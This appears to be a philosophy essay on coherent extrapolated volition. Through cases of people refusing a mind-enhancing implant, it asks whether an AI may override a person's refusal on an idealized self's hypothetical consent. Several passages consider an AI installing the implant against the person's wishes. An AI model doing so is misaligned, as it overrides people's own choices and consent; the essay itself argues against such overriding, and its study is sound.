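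The choice of members could determine the outcome for Ben. If nine procedures out of ten speed up his mind, a nine-to-one vote for the implant may be no better evidence than a single vote. If every procedure must supply full information, all the members will have superhuman minds, and even a unanimous vote could result from what they have in common. Agreement is stronger evidence when some members have ordinary minds. A(Ben) and B(Ben) would then disagree, and a rule requiring near-unanimity before the AI acts would leave Ben alone.

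According to a recent philosophical proposal, a person may have many idealized selves, all fully informed and consistent, and none has authority over the others. The actual person chooses which of them to trust, and the chosen self then decides freely on the person's behalf, as a trustee would. The person choosing is still fallible, but every candidate is already free of the mistakes that idealizing was meant to correct, so the choice can't bring them back. Ben might pick B(Ben), who shares his love of effort, or he might find that he admires A(Ben) more than he expected.

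However, the proposal assumes that Ben is aware of all his idealized selves, which is impossible for a human. If those selves have minds like galaxy Joe's, he will have to choose from summaries, and whoever writes the summaries may in effect choose for him.

The order of the steps may matter more than any of these repairs alone. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggests idealizing in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next, but concedes that even these involve value judgements. For long extrapolations, Yudkowsky would similarly let people's medium-distance selves, whose views they could come to share after enough education and argument, decide whether to go on to selves that nobody now could understand. He writes that he can see handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but only for a comprehensible reason. In Ben's case, the AI would run procedure B first and ask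 B(Ben) whether it should consult a faster Ben at all. If B(Ben) said yes, A(Ben)'s opinion would have the backing of someone who had never had the faster mind. If he said no, the AI's only reason to run procedure A would be that A(Ben) would have approved of it.

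## Why should an idealized self have authority over the actual person?

Suppose the AI has settled on a procedure for idealizing Ben, and the idealized Ben says that the actual Ben should have the implant. Ben could object that the idealized Ben isn't him. Or he could concede that they are the same person, or near enough, and ask why he should do what the idealized Ben says. Either objection could be right when the other is wrong. A patient gives weight to a doctor's warning although the doctor is somebody else, and a man of fifty can ignore a letter of instructions he wrote to himself at fifteen.

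### Is it still Ben?

The idealized Ben is imagined, or at most simulated, so he isn't literally Ben. But we can ask whether Ben would still exist, and still be himself, after the changes that would make him like the idealized Ben.

DeGrazia (2005) distinguishes two senses of identity in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*. Numerical identity is the relation a thing has to itself over time, as when a car with some new parts is still the same car. Narrative identity is a person's self-conception, including their central values, the story they would tell of their life, and the people and roles they identify with. Someone who asks "Who am I?" in a midlife crisis is worried about narrative identity.

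Many philosophers explain numerical identity by psychological continuity. The best-known modern version is in Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. It starts from direct connections between a person at different times, such as remembering an earlier experience, acting on an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or a character trait. Two stages of a life are continuous if a chain of stages links them and each stage is strongly connected to the next, even if the two ends have little in common. Suppose the Ben who reflects for 38 years keeps 95% of his remaining connections to the man who started each year (an invented figure). At the end he has about 14% of them left, since 0.95³⁸ ≈ 0.14, but the chain has no gap in it. With enough links, a similar chain could run from Joe Carlsmith to galaxy Joe. Parfit himself thought that identity matters less than we suppose, and that what matters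 is continuity and connectedness. On his view, Ben should worry less about whether the idealized man is him and more about how strongly the two are connected.

DeGrazia prefers a biological account, on which a person continues to exist for as long as the human organism stays alive. But he thinks the person survives enhancement on either account, because the organism stays alive and the enhanced person remembers life before enhancement and keeps most of the same intentions. He suspects that much of the worry about "becoming a new person" comes from confusing numerical identity with narrative identity. Enhancement changes only narrative identity, as getting fit or mastering a skill does, whereas disrupting numerical identity would destroy the person.

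So Ben would survive the implant. That removes one objection to it, but it doesn't give the man who would wake up afterwards any say over whether Ben should have the operation. DeGrazia's defence of changing even a person's central traits assumes that the person autonomously agrees, which Ben doesn't. One of DeGrazia's examples is Darian, an academic who seeks genetic changes to remember more and sleep less.

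The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that radical enhancement, which raises abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans, threatens something important even if the person survives. He accepts moderate enhancement, to levels within or close to the present human range. John Danaher's *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014) recounts part of the argument. Agar holds that our identities depend on autobiographical memory, and that we remember by reconstructing the past with whatever mental resources we have at the time. If so, a mind far beyond the human range would reconstruct its human past with very different mental resources.

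Motives matter here as well as memory. Davies (2017) explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* that Agar expects people to care less about their links to their old lives after radical enhancement, however determined they were beforehand to keep them. Agar imagines a couple in which only one partner is enhanced and then finds their shared interests too simple to enjoy. If both are enhanced, he thinks their new interests will probably diverge.

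Agar also uses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping humans. According to a review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the transformed people keep all their personal memories but have the aliens' values. Memory can therefore connect a person to someone they would have dreaded becoming. These "pod people" are glad of the change, and Agar doesn't think their lives are objectively bad, but he still thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become one.

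Davies finds some of Agar's predictions too pessimistic, and he doesn't think the argument needs to appeal to human values in particular. A young radical who fears that she will become a ruthless capitalist like her father has a similar reason to resist, even though ruthless capitalists are human too. The argument depends instead on how much the threatened value matters to the person. This version fits Ben better than Agar's does, since many humans don't share Ben's love of slow work.

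Ben's implant might be only a moderate enhancement by Agar's standard, but an idealized Ben with full information would be radically enhanced. So Agar's argument may be stronger against letting the idealized Ben decide than against the implant itself.

Still, an idealized self can deserve a hearing without being the same person as the actual one. Shemmer reports that Connie Rosati, whose objections to ideal advisors came up earlier, considers a person who protests that her fully informed self is "not really her". Rosati thinks this protest may not be decisive, because the informed self can still have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person look for a better-informed view.

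### Wanting something for Ben

An idealized Ben may want hard problems and a quick mind for himself, but on Railton's advice version, only what he wants for the actual Ben counts. This helps Ben up to a point, because an advisor who loves speed could still see that it would spoil something Ben enjoys. Similarly, a person with a trained palate might not recommend an expensive wine to someone who would hardly taste the difference.

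However, the advisor needs some standard for turning his own wants into advice, and Shemmer argues that Railton doesn't provide one. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but his wanting it doesn't make it good for the neighbour. We could tell the idealized Ben to be benevolent, or to recommend only what Ben would enjoy, but either instruction relies on a prior idea of what is good for Ben, which is what the theory is trying to define.

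One of Shemmer's cases shows that the advice version may give little protection. He imagines a gay man whose fully informed self has become a homophobe. The informed self doesn't want the man to marry a woman, because he knows this wouldn't make the man, as he is now, better off. Instead, he wants the man to start changing his desires. An idealized Ben might likewise see that the implant would make the present Ben unhappy, and advise him to work on wanting it. He would be taking account of what the present Ben is like, as Railton asks, but treating it as a fault to fix.

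Shemmer therefore adds the condition that the informed self must be able, in principle, to justify its advice to the actual person or to somebody whom that person could reasonably trust. Otherwise the advice is an imposition. If someone is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin, advice to stop meets the condition, because they could look at the evidence and would rather not die. It is different if someone has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and their informed self has tried vanilla and thinks it wonderful. Shemmer argues that this informed self can't justify recommending vanilla, because vanilla doesn't serve any aim the person already has. Ana's refusal is like the petrol case, while Ben's is more like the ice cream case, except that he also has an aim that the implant would frustrate.

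This seems too strict about ice cream. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, holds that if someone would like butter pecan once he tried it, it suits him even if he doesn't want it now. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is giving the child a real reason. Sobel is probably right about ice cream. Norlin, summarizing Rosati, notes that a person can eat licorice ice cream without acquiring new tastes. The implant, however, might give Ben the tastes by which he would then judge it. If someone tells him he would love it, he can reasonably ask whether it suits him as he is or would turn him into someone it suits.

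### Sobel, Rosati and the parliament

Sobel defended idealization in 2009, but he had earlier been one of its main critics. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he called the appeal to fully informed preferences unworkable.

Two of Sobel's four objections concern an advisor who lives many lives with amnesia in between. He also uses first kisses to explain why such an advisor seems necessary. Someone who has already kissed many people can't find out what another kiss would have been like as their first.

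Another objection is that a person may have more than one idealized self. What a person values changes over time, so a fully informed Ben of thirty may disagree with a fully informed Ben of seventy, whose memory has begun to fail. It seems arbitrary to pick one age. Combining their views requires some way to weigh their values against each other, and we can't assume that they would agree on one.

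The remaining objection, that the idealized self may think his actual counterpart better off dead, matters most to people who refuse enhancement. In a hypothetical example, Ben's life scores 60 and his idealized self's scores 1,000, on a scale where a life at zero is no better than not living at all. Ben's life is well worth living on this scale, but if his idealized self measures it against his own, he sees only a loss of 940.

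The judge's advice may then be hostile. Even if it isn't, it may be useless, because Ben needs help with much smaller differences. Suppose Ben is choosing between a life that scores 60 and one that scores 65. These are 940 and 935 points below what the judge is used to, so he may hardly bother to distinguish them. Ben gains little if the judge feels pity instead of contempt, since a judge who pities unaided thinkers will want to rescue Ben by giving him the implant.

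Rosati's 1995 objections concern what the advisor would have to be like. Norlin illustrates one with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To be fully informed, her idealized self must feel the discomfort this causes, and so must have an empathy that she lacks. She may be no more moved by that self's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self. The example doesn't entirely favour refusers, though, because the woman does seem to be missing something. Ben may likewise have something to learn from his idealized self, even though he doesn't care what that self thinks.

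Her other argument is that no one can appreciate, from a single viewpoint, all the lives the advisor has to compare. To appreciate both Ben's month of struggle and an afternoon's rapid work, the advisor would have to be somewhat like Ben and somewhat like a man who has stopped missing the struggle. Norlin doubts that this makes such an advisor impossible, but Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against Railton's view as it is usually stated.

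Muehlhauser and his co-author reply to Sobel's objections on behalf of a personal CEV, meaning the extrapolated volition of one individual. They argue that a theory defining what is good for Ben has to be right in every case, but a personal CEV is only a method for an AI to find out what is good for him. It therefore needs only reasonable accuracy and could survive some bad advisors. Their parliament of differently extrapolated selves also helps. Its members can combine their views by voting and trading, and none of them needs amnesia because none has to live more than one life. They concede that the parliament may not escape the "better off dead" objection and that no member could compare his own life with all the others from experience.

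The parliament deals fairly well with the amnesia problem. It deals less well with the many voices, because someone has to choose the voting rule, and that choice may determine who wins. It does nothing about contempt that most members share. The actual Ben has no seat, and the members may have interests of their own. For example, a member who wants there to be more people like him has a reason to vote for whatever would turn Ben into him.

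The reply about accuracy is better, but it reduces the result to an estimate. Sobel discusses an argument by the philosopher David Enoch about checking the time. We make sure that a watch has a charged battery because the time is independent of the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery couldn't make the watch wrong. On the accuracy reply, a personal CEV is one estimate of what is good for Ben, and his refusal is another. His refusal may well be the less reliable of the two, but an AI should try to explain why they disagree before it ignores one of them.

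Enoch argues that philosophers who think idealized desires make things good have no good reason to idealize them. Sobel answers that idealization has an independent aim, which is to forecast accurately what each option would be like. Similarly, people testing ice cream flavours might clean their palates first so that toothpaste doesn't affect the taste. The need for an accurate forecast is a good reason to show Ben what life with the implant is like, but not to change him in ways that don't improve the forecast.

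### Where the authority comes from

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith describes a friend who was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject this Voldemort and the parts of himself that produced it. Even if he would become such a person under conditions he had thought ideal, this is only another fact about him, and he still has to choose how to respond to it.

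This answer draws on a contrast between passive and active ethics. People who are passive about their values treat them as already fixed somewhere, perhaps in an idealized self, and try to conform to them. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, she should do whatever she would now do. But what she would do is try to do what she should, so her reasoning is circular. At some point someone has to choose without copying anyone else. Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are candidate advisors, and that the actual person decides how far to defer to each. He admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice can be neither arbitrary nor an attempt to match some further standard.

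If this is right, A(Ben) chose at some point to care less about the struggle, so he can't claim merely to be reporting what Ben's values were all along. Ben can choose too, and it isn't clear why A(Ben)'s choice should replace his.

The strongest reply is that we already defer to our better-informed selves, and that we don't seem free to do otherwise. In one of Carlsmith's own examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Alfred can't make it happy by ignoring the version of himself who knows this. Sobel points out that visitors ask local people where to eat, and it would be very odd to reject the advice because the resulting desires felt alien. Ana wants to keep her mind in good order, and the implant doesn't cause dementia, so she is making a mistake whether or not she chooses to listen to an idealized Ana.

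Carlsmith agrees that a person who already values something can be wrong about how to get it. But in Ana's case the authority comes from her own aim and the evidence, and an idealized Ana who repeats the evidence adds nothing to it. Correcting her mistake also doesn't mean she agrees to the enhancement, since she may have other reasons for refusing. Ben, unlike Ana, has made no mistake about how to get what he values. Carlsmith gives eight examples of errors that idealization might correct, and thinks only Alfred's is straightforwardly of this kind. Most of the others involve giving up some values or ranking some above others. He wonders whether too much of idealization's appeal comes from people mistaking it for the simpler task of correcting errors like Alfred's.

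An idealized self may also have authority because the person plans to become it. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, argues that parents should stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army, even if the child argues persuasively, because the future adult will be better informed and might reject the choice. Most children also want to grow up. Agar thinks adults who expect radical enhancement should judge their present choices by what their enhanced selves will know. Adults who don't expect it can reject an enhanced judge's verdict on their love for a spouse or for Jane Austen's novels.

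Expecting to become the enhanced self can't be enough, though. Otherwise an AI could give A(Ben) authority by announcing that it would install the implant anyway. The comparison with children works better if the person also wants to become that self.

Some people want that, or are at least curious. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, thinks that we can only choose by our present values, even when the choice will change them, but that those values usually include some openness to change. People train as doctors or have children knowing that they will come to care about different things. Blackford adds that radical enhancement is harder to choose in this way because there is nobody who has gone through it and could serve as a model. If Ben has some of this openness, his own values give him a reason to listen to A(Ben). If he also has an ideal of himself as someone who works things out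 unaided, that ideal counts too. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, proposes treating such ideals as part of a person's motives, so an idealization that began by removing Ben's ideal would leave out part of what motivates him.

An idealized self is therefore most useful as evidence. A(Ben) can describe from experience what it is like to have a fast mind, which no unenhanced Ben can do. But his answers to narrow questions, such as whether finding a solution still feels like an achievement, are more useful than his overall verdict on the implant. Ben can weigh those answers by his own values, whereas the verdict already reflects A(Ben)'s different values.

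The idealized self can also give advice if he has reasons that Ben, or someone Ben trusts, could in principle accept. Dev endorses his idealized self a little more than Ben does, because he wishes he were more like the Dev who isn't afraid. That wish gives the unafraid Dev some authority over how to treat the fear, but not over whether to have the implant.

It is hard to find any basis for letting the idealized Ben command the actual Ben. His greater knowledge makes him worth consulting, but Ben never agreed to obey him, even if they are the same person. His yes is only hypothetical consent, which Ben has not given but would give under stated conditions. An AI that installed the implant because of it would need a further argument for overriding Ben, and the decision would be the AI's own.

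## Can the wish to be a certain kind of person protect a refusal?

Dev wishes he weren't afraid of surgery, and Ben wishes to be someone who does without help. CEV's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" is meant for wishes like these. An AI that followed the clause would have to discount Dev's reason for refusing and give extra weight to Ben's.

### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky explains the clause with two versions of a story about Fred. In the simpler one, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Killing Steve on Fred's behalf would not help Fred. In the harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts other people and somebody needs to stop him.

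An AI that could read Fred's mind would also learn that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. He hopes to become a "celestial being" of pure energy who hates nobody, an idea from the worldview of his home islands. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. It traces his decision to kill Steve back to simple hatred and finds that his other reasons are rationalizations. It then models a Fred with less hatred, who rejects the killing and is horrified by his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, and notes that this is a medium-distance extrapolation.

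The clause lets the AI weaken Fred's hatred in its model because Fred wants to be rid of it. Ben has no wish to care less about effort, so the clause doesn't let the AI model a Ben who has stopped caring and then report that he accepts the implant. The AI could still run the other checks, predicting whether his wish to do without the implant will last and looking for a hidden motive behind it. If Ben talks about effort because he is ashamed of being scared of surgery, his case is the same as Dev's.

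### Wants about wants

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives an influential account of the wish to be a certain kind of person. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, another desire. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, and he thinks a being must have such volitions to be a person.

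Frankfurt compares two addicts with equally irresistible cravings. One hates his addiction and fights it. Because he sides with his desire to abstain, he can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Dev is like the first addict, because fear makes him refuse and he wishes it didn't. Ben wants his love of effort to guide him, and it does.

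Frankfurt also imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can understand them better. The doctor has no desire to take the drug and may even make sure he can't. Dev could be in a similar position if he wants to lose his fear only because he admires courage.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, contrasts two men who reject their own sexual desires. One thinks the desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them, so by his own standards he loses nothing by abstaining. The other chooses celibacy because he expects it to be the most fulfilling life for him, though he admits that sex has some value. Dev would lose nothing he values if his fear went away. Ben is more like the celibate, since he can agree that a fast mind would be good and still decline it. If an idealized Ben describes how good a fast mind is, he may only be describing a loss that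 Ben has already accepted, unless the loss is much bigger than Ben thought.

### Choosing what the AI extrapolates

A refuser might also appeal to the companion clause, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which Yudkowsky explains as meaning that the extrapolation draws only on what the person would want included. The AI would ask "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" before asking what kind of AI the extrapolated Fred would want. Dev could use this clause to keep his fear out of the extrapolation.

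Including Ben's love of effort may not be enough, because the AI may still predict that the love will fade as he learns and thinks. To prevent that, Ben would need a say in both whether his ideal counts and how the AI extrapolates it. Yudkowsky's requirement that the procedure be consistent under reflection gives him some support. If Ben would object, on reflection, to relying on any version of himself that had lost the ideal, then he doesn't want a procedure that does so. But it is unclear which Ben the AI should ask. The question about Fred is about what he wants, while the gloss is about what a person *would* want, and an AI could put the second question to a Ben who had already changed.

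Chloe might not want a machine to extrapolate her at all. Yudkowsky considers an AI that learns to predict people and then predicts that they wouldn't want predictions from "a mere machine without an immortal soul". The attempt would then fail harmlessly. More generally, if the extrapolation shows that we wouldn't want anyone to act on our extrapolated volitions, the AI replaces itself with something else or shuts down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky calls this an escape hatch. It doesn't help Chloe much, because the AI must extrapolate people before it can discover the objection, and the objection has to come from humanity, not from her alone.

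### Ideal first or knowledge first

Whether Chloe's refusal stands can depend on the order in which the AI takes two steps. Suppose her religion's ban on implants rests on one sentence of scripture, and historians have good evidence, which she has never seen, that a copyist garbled it. The original sentence had nothing to do with the mind. In one step, the AI uses its model of Chloe to work out who she wishes to be and holds that answer fixed. In the other, it adds the information about the copyist to the model. The table shows what happens to her refusal under each order, for three versions of her ideal. "Falls" means that her religious reason for refusing is gone, though she might still not want the implant.

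| Chloe's ideal | Ideal fixed first | Knowledge added first |
|---|---|---|
| To keep God's law, whatever it is | Falls | Falls |
| To leave her mind as God made it, only because of the ban | Stands | Falls |
| To leave her mind as God made it, for its own sake | Stands | Stands |

In the first row, it makes no difference whether the AI fixes Chloe's ideal first or adds the knowledge first. Either way, she wants to keep the law and now knows that it doesn't forbid implants. In the second row, an AI that fixes her ideal first holds her to it after she has lost her only reason for it. If the AI adds the knowledge first, she no longer names that ideal when it asks who she wishes to be.

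Fred's story shows how the third row is possible. His wish to stop hating came with a belief in celestial beings but survives when he loses that belief. Chloe might similarly have come to value gratitude for the mind she has, and a copyist's mistake is no reason to stop valuing it. However, Fred's belief that hatred never justifies killing also supported his wish. An AI would have to check whether anything in Chloe's life supports her ideal in the same way.

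So the order matters only in the second row, and there it seems fairer to Chloe to add the knowledge first. Holding her ideal fixed would be like giving Fred box A because he asked for it before anyone told him where the diamond was. This is less clear when the AI has to add much more than one fact about a manuscript. If Chloe would give up her ideal only after decades of philosophy had ended her belief in God, she might by then have changed in many ways that have nothing to do with the evidence.

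Yudkowsky doesn't commit to either order. He puts the question of which desires to include near the start, which suggests asking Chloe before teaching her anything. But he also has the AI check Fred's wish against what Fred will later learn. In a reply to a question about how volitions come to agree, he would allow the AI to try a different order of evaluation if the first produced no coherent result. He doesn't say which orders he means. If they are these two, whether Chloe's refusal holds could depend on which order produces more agreement among everyone else.

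An AI could instead run both. If Chloe's refusal stands either way, it doesn't depend on the mistake about the manuscript. If it stands only when the AI fixes her ideal first, the AI has learned why she refuses but not yet whether she would want the implant.

### Why an ideal should outrank a desire

Carlsmith doubts that people's wishes about procedure should have authority over their other wishes, and his doubt extends to ideals. His example in *On the limits of idealized values* is Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't have it. Both are just desires. Watson had made much the same objection to Frankfurt. If second-order volitions are themselves only desires, adding them to a conflict increases the number of "contenders" without giving any of them a special place.

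Frankfurt anticipated the problem and replied that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so there is no further question about whether they want to want it. Watson finds this arbitrary because Frankfurt only asserts that the questions will stop. Frankfurt also concedes in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake.

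Watson looks instead at what people value. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends they would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. On this view, Harriet's wish takes priority because it expresses what she thinks is good, not because it is about another desire. Watson adds that people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, rather than which of their desires they would like to act on.

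Watson's view defends Ben better than Frankfurt's does, because Ben doesn't need any ideal of himself. He only has to think that slow, unaided work is worth doing. David Enoch similarly holds that autonomy includes living by one's own deep commitments. But Watson's view also gives an AI a reason to look closely at Chloe. He describes people whose upbringing has left them with an aversion to divorce, though they see no justification for staying married. If Chloe recoiled from the implant in this way and no longer thought the ban made sense, her refusal would sound like a moral conviction but wouldn't be one.

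There is also evidence that examples like Fred's persuade us for the wrong reason. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, reverses the usual addiction example. Sandra feels a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she didn't, because her friends use it and she wants to fit in. People tend to think the aversion belongs to her true self, even though she rejects it. In a more neutral case, Sandra feels drawn to one university subject but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she ought to study another. Most people see the unreflective pull as more truly hers. Knobe explains both results by proposing that people take someone's true self to be whatever draws that person towards what is good.

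Earlier studies found that our beliefs about what a person values seem to depend on whether we ourselves find their behaviour morally good or bad. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) ran five experiments with the materials from those studies and traced the pattern to beliefs about a true self.

These results are about how people judge one another, so they don't prove that our ideals have no authority. But they make Fred and Steve a poor test of the clause, because nearly everyone thinks killing Steve would be wrong. Suppose instead that Fred pities Steve but wishes he were a ruthless man who could kill him. An AI that only followed the clause would count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky writes elsewhere in the essay that he would decline to help with certain things even if people coherently wanted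 them, and he thinks a CEV should decline too. But that objection to the killing wouldn't come from who Fred wishes to be.

People disagree about whether the implant is good, so designers may read their own opinion into Ben. Those who like implants may see his occasional curiosity as the real Ben and his ideal as a hang-up, and those who dislike them may see the reverse. An AI that learned from human judgements about what people "really" want could learn to do the same. To check for this, designers could give it the opposite case, a person who feels a pull towards unaided work but wishes to be someone who embraces enhancement. If the AI favours the ideal in one case and the pull in the other, it is probably following somebody's view of implants.

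### When ideals conflict

Ben might have more than one ideal. Suppose he does medical research and wishes to be someone who works things out unaided, but also someone who finds cures. The implant would help him find cures. Frankfurt thinks that a person with an unresolved conflict like this may have no second-order volition, and in severe cases may be unable to act. Watson similarly suspects that someone whose standpoint is split badly enough has no standpoint.

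In CEV, the conflict between Ben's ideals would show up as spread, meaning that the AI couldn't confidently predict what he would want. Yudkowsky notes that uncertainty about what kind of person to be may affect hundreds or millions of other decisions. A settled ideal can make decisions more predictable. Someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. For Ben, the rule about keeping options open presumably means no implant for now, with the clinic's offer still available. His refusal would be about as well protected as if he were wholehearted, but only until the AI could predict which ideal he would settle on.

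Carlsmith worries that people's decisions about their own idealization could depend on the weather or on what they had for breakfast. An AI that models Ben on the morning after a patient's death may get a different answer from one that models him after a good week of slow work, and neither answer would resolve the conflict.

### Protecting a prejudice

If ideals can protect Ben's and Chloe's refusals, they might also protect a bigot's. A man might refuse the implant because he despises its inventor's ethnic group and wishes to stay "pure". If an AI holds that ideal fixed before adding facts, no facts about the group will change his refusal. He would be as safe from correction as Ana would be if she chose a procedure that hid the evidence on dementia.

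Another version of the story about the boxes gives part of an answer. Fred refuses even to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled. An AI could test an ideal in the same way, by asking whether the person would feel cheated on learning that the belief behind it was false. If the man would be furious to discover that he had gone without the implant because of a lie about his neighbours, his refusal is muddled and deserves less weight. Chloe might honestly say that she would rather have kept faith because of a mistaken belief than have broken it and happened to be right, in which case her refusal is not muddled.

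A thorough bigot could pass this test, because he might not mind being wrong. His ideal would then protect his refusal as much as Chloe's protects hers. But it would protect only his own choice to go without an implant, which affects other people very little. If he also wanted to keep implants from the people he despises, his ideal would not justify that.

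## Do extrapolation proposals assume that enhancement is good?

Designers who like implants may end up with an AI that finds a Ben who likes them too. Some critics suspect that CEV leans this way already, because of who wrote it and how. The charge comes in three versions, and each needs different evidence:

- **Authorship:** the people behind the proposal were transhumanists, who want people to develop and use enhancement technologies, and the proposal serves their cause.
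- **Conditions:** the changes that produce an idealized self, above all "thought faster", favour traits that transhumanists prize.
- **Convergence:** the method supposes that values come together as minds grow, so a refusal like Ben's looks like a stage that people leave behind.

### The transhumanist background

Yudkowsky is open about his sympathies in the 2004 essay. Besides disliking ageing and death, he looks forward to a time when "stars and galaxies become our cities", and he wants CEV to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". He also lists things that later generations might see as crimes, as we now see slavery, including keeping chimpanzees in cages, not knowing the basic laws of physics, and living without sandestins, the magical servants in Jack Vance's fantasy novels. Someone who wrote that list could easily add living with an unimproved memory. But the list also includes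 sending children to school, so it isn't really a programme for making people cleverer.

The essay also contains contrary advice. Yudkowsky's one recommendation for humanity after the singularity, the point at which superintelligence transforms the world, is "Take it sloooow", and he invites readers to call him "a neanderthal conservative". His caution about changing people seems to favor Ben, but in the same paragraph he explains that he no longer wants to rule out every effect on people who haven't consented, because he had come to think that a world without such effects would lose much of human nature.

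The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues openly for enhancement in his 2008 essay *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He calls a being posthuman if its healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacities greatly exceed what any present human could reach without new technology. He argues that some ways of being posthuman would be very good, and that it could be very good for humans to become posthuman in those ways. Ben can dispute this as a claim about what is good, but it would be harder for him to dispute the same view if it were presented to him as a finding about his own deeper wishes.

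In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the far broader accusation that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from values rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps its members avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether we learn anything from applying one label to such loosely connected beliefs.

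Gebru and Torres's charge of ableism matters most for people who refuse enhancement. Under CEV, a more capable version of a person helps decide what should happen to the less capable one, and eugenicists also thought that more capable people should decide such things for others. Many eugenicists used compulsion, which is what Ben has to fear. But a shared history doesn't prove that the formula is biased, because a procedure can be fair or unfair whether or not its author is a transhumanist.

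### Advice for an opponent

Yudkowsky guards against bias with a thought experiment. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers capable of building a superintelligence. They keep all their moral views but fear ruining the future of Islam through some mistake they can't see. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing the AI instead. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that is general enough to correct deep errors and acceptable to someone who doesn't yet know he is making them, and they should then follow that advice themselves.

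Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give the terrorists, and resolves to follow it himself. He thinks they would tell him to extrapolate himself under CEV's own conditions rather than trust his present self. Since they couldn't get him to extrapolate only Muslims, they would ask him to include everyone. They would also want him to extrapolate far enough that everyone would recognize the truth of Islam, as they expect would happen.

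In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) take the story to mean that the atheist and the fundamentalists discover a single volition they agree on. This isn't quite right, because they agree only on a procedure, which each side still hopes will prove it right. The paper's stronger objection is that communities differ in which kinds of argument they accept, and that long chains of hypothetical reasoning persuade only some people. Yudkowsky's terrorists have studied evolutionary psychology and Bayesian decision theory, so he has given them much of his own idea of good reasoning before asking for their advice.

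We can run the same experiment on enhancement by supposing that the programmers think enhancing a mind corrupts it. A transhumanist wouldn't persuade them by advising them to consult people with extra neurons, just as the terrorists wouldn't succeed by recommending the Qur'an. The programmers might well agree to give people the facts, plenty of time, and others to argue with. So Yudkowsky's argument supports most of his formula, but not the extra neurons that he includes under "thought faster".

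### Reasons for the conditions

A procedure can favour an outcome without naming it, as when a town lets only its cyclists vote on closing a road to cars. So CEV could favour enhancement even if, as a defender can say, it names no outcome. Yudkowsky grants that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," though he won't write even a bill of rights into the first program, because he expects that he would get at least three rights in ten wrong.

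The conditions therefore need their own justification, and Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, doubts that philosophers who rely on idealized desires usually have one. Philosophers turn from actual desires to informed ones because of cases like Sobel's, in which a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Enoch objects that avoiding such counterexamples isn't reason enough to idealize, since many different theories could be made to fit the same cases, and that without a further rationale the idealization is ad hoc.

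The charge partly fits CEV. Yudkowsky introduces several of his conditions with a story in which someone's actual wish leads them astray, such as Fred's box or the banana and the teddy bear. A condition that fixes the problem in one story may have a quite different effect when applied to Ben. However, Enoch is less critical of theories that openly propose to revise our ordinary thinking about value, and it is fair to treat CEV similarly because it is a proposal for building something.

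Sobel replies that anyone who wanted to rig an idealization would be unlikely to choose one whose results are so hard to predict. This is a good answer to the suspicion of deliberate rigging, including in CEV, but a procedure can be biased without anyone intending it. Sobel wants idealization to provide an accurate forecast of each option, which supports "knew more" much better than it supports greater mental capacity. He notes that Bernard Williams required only that the idealized person have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

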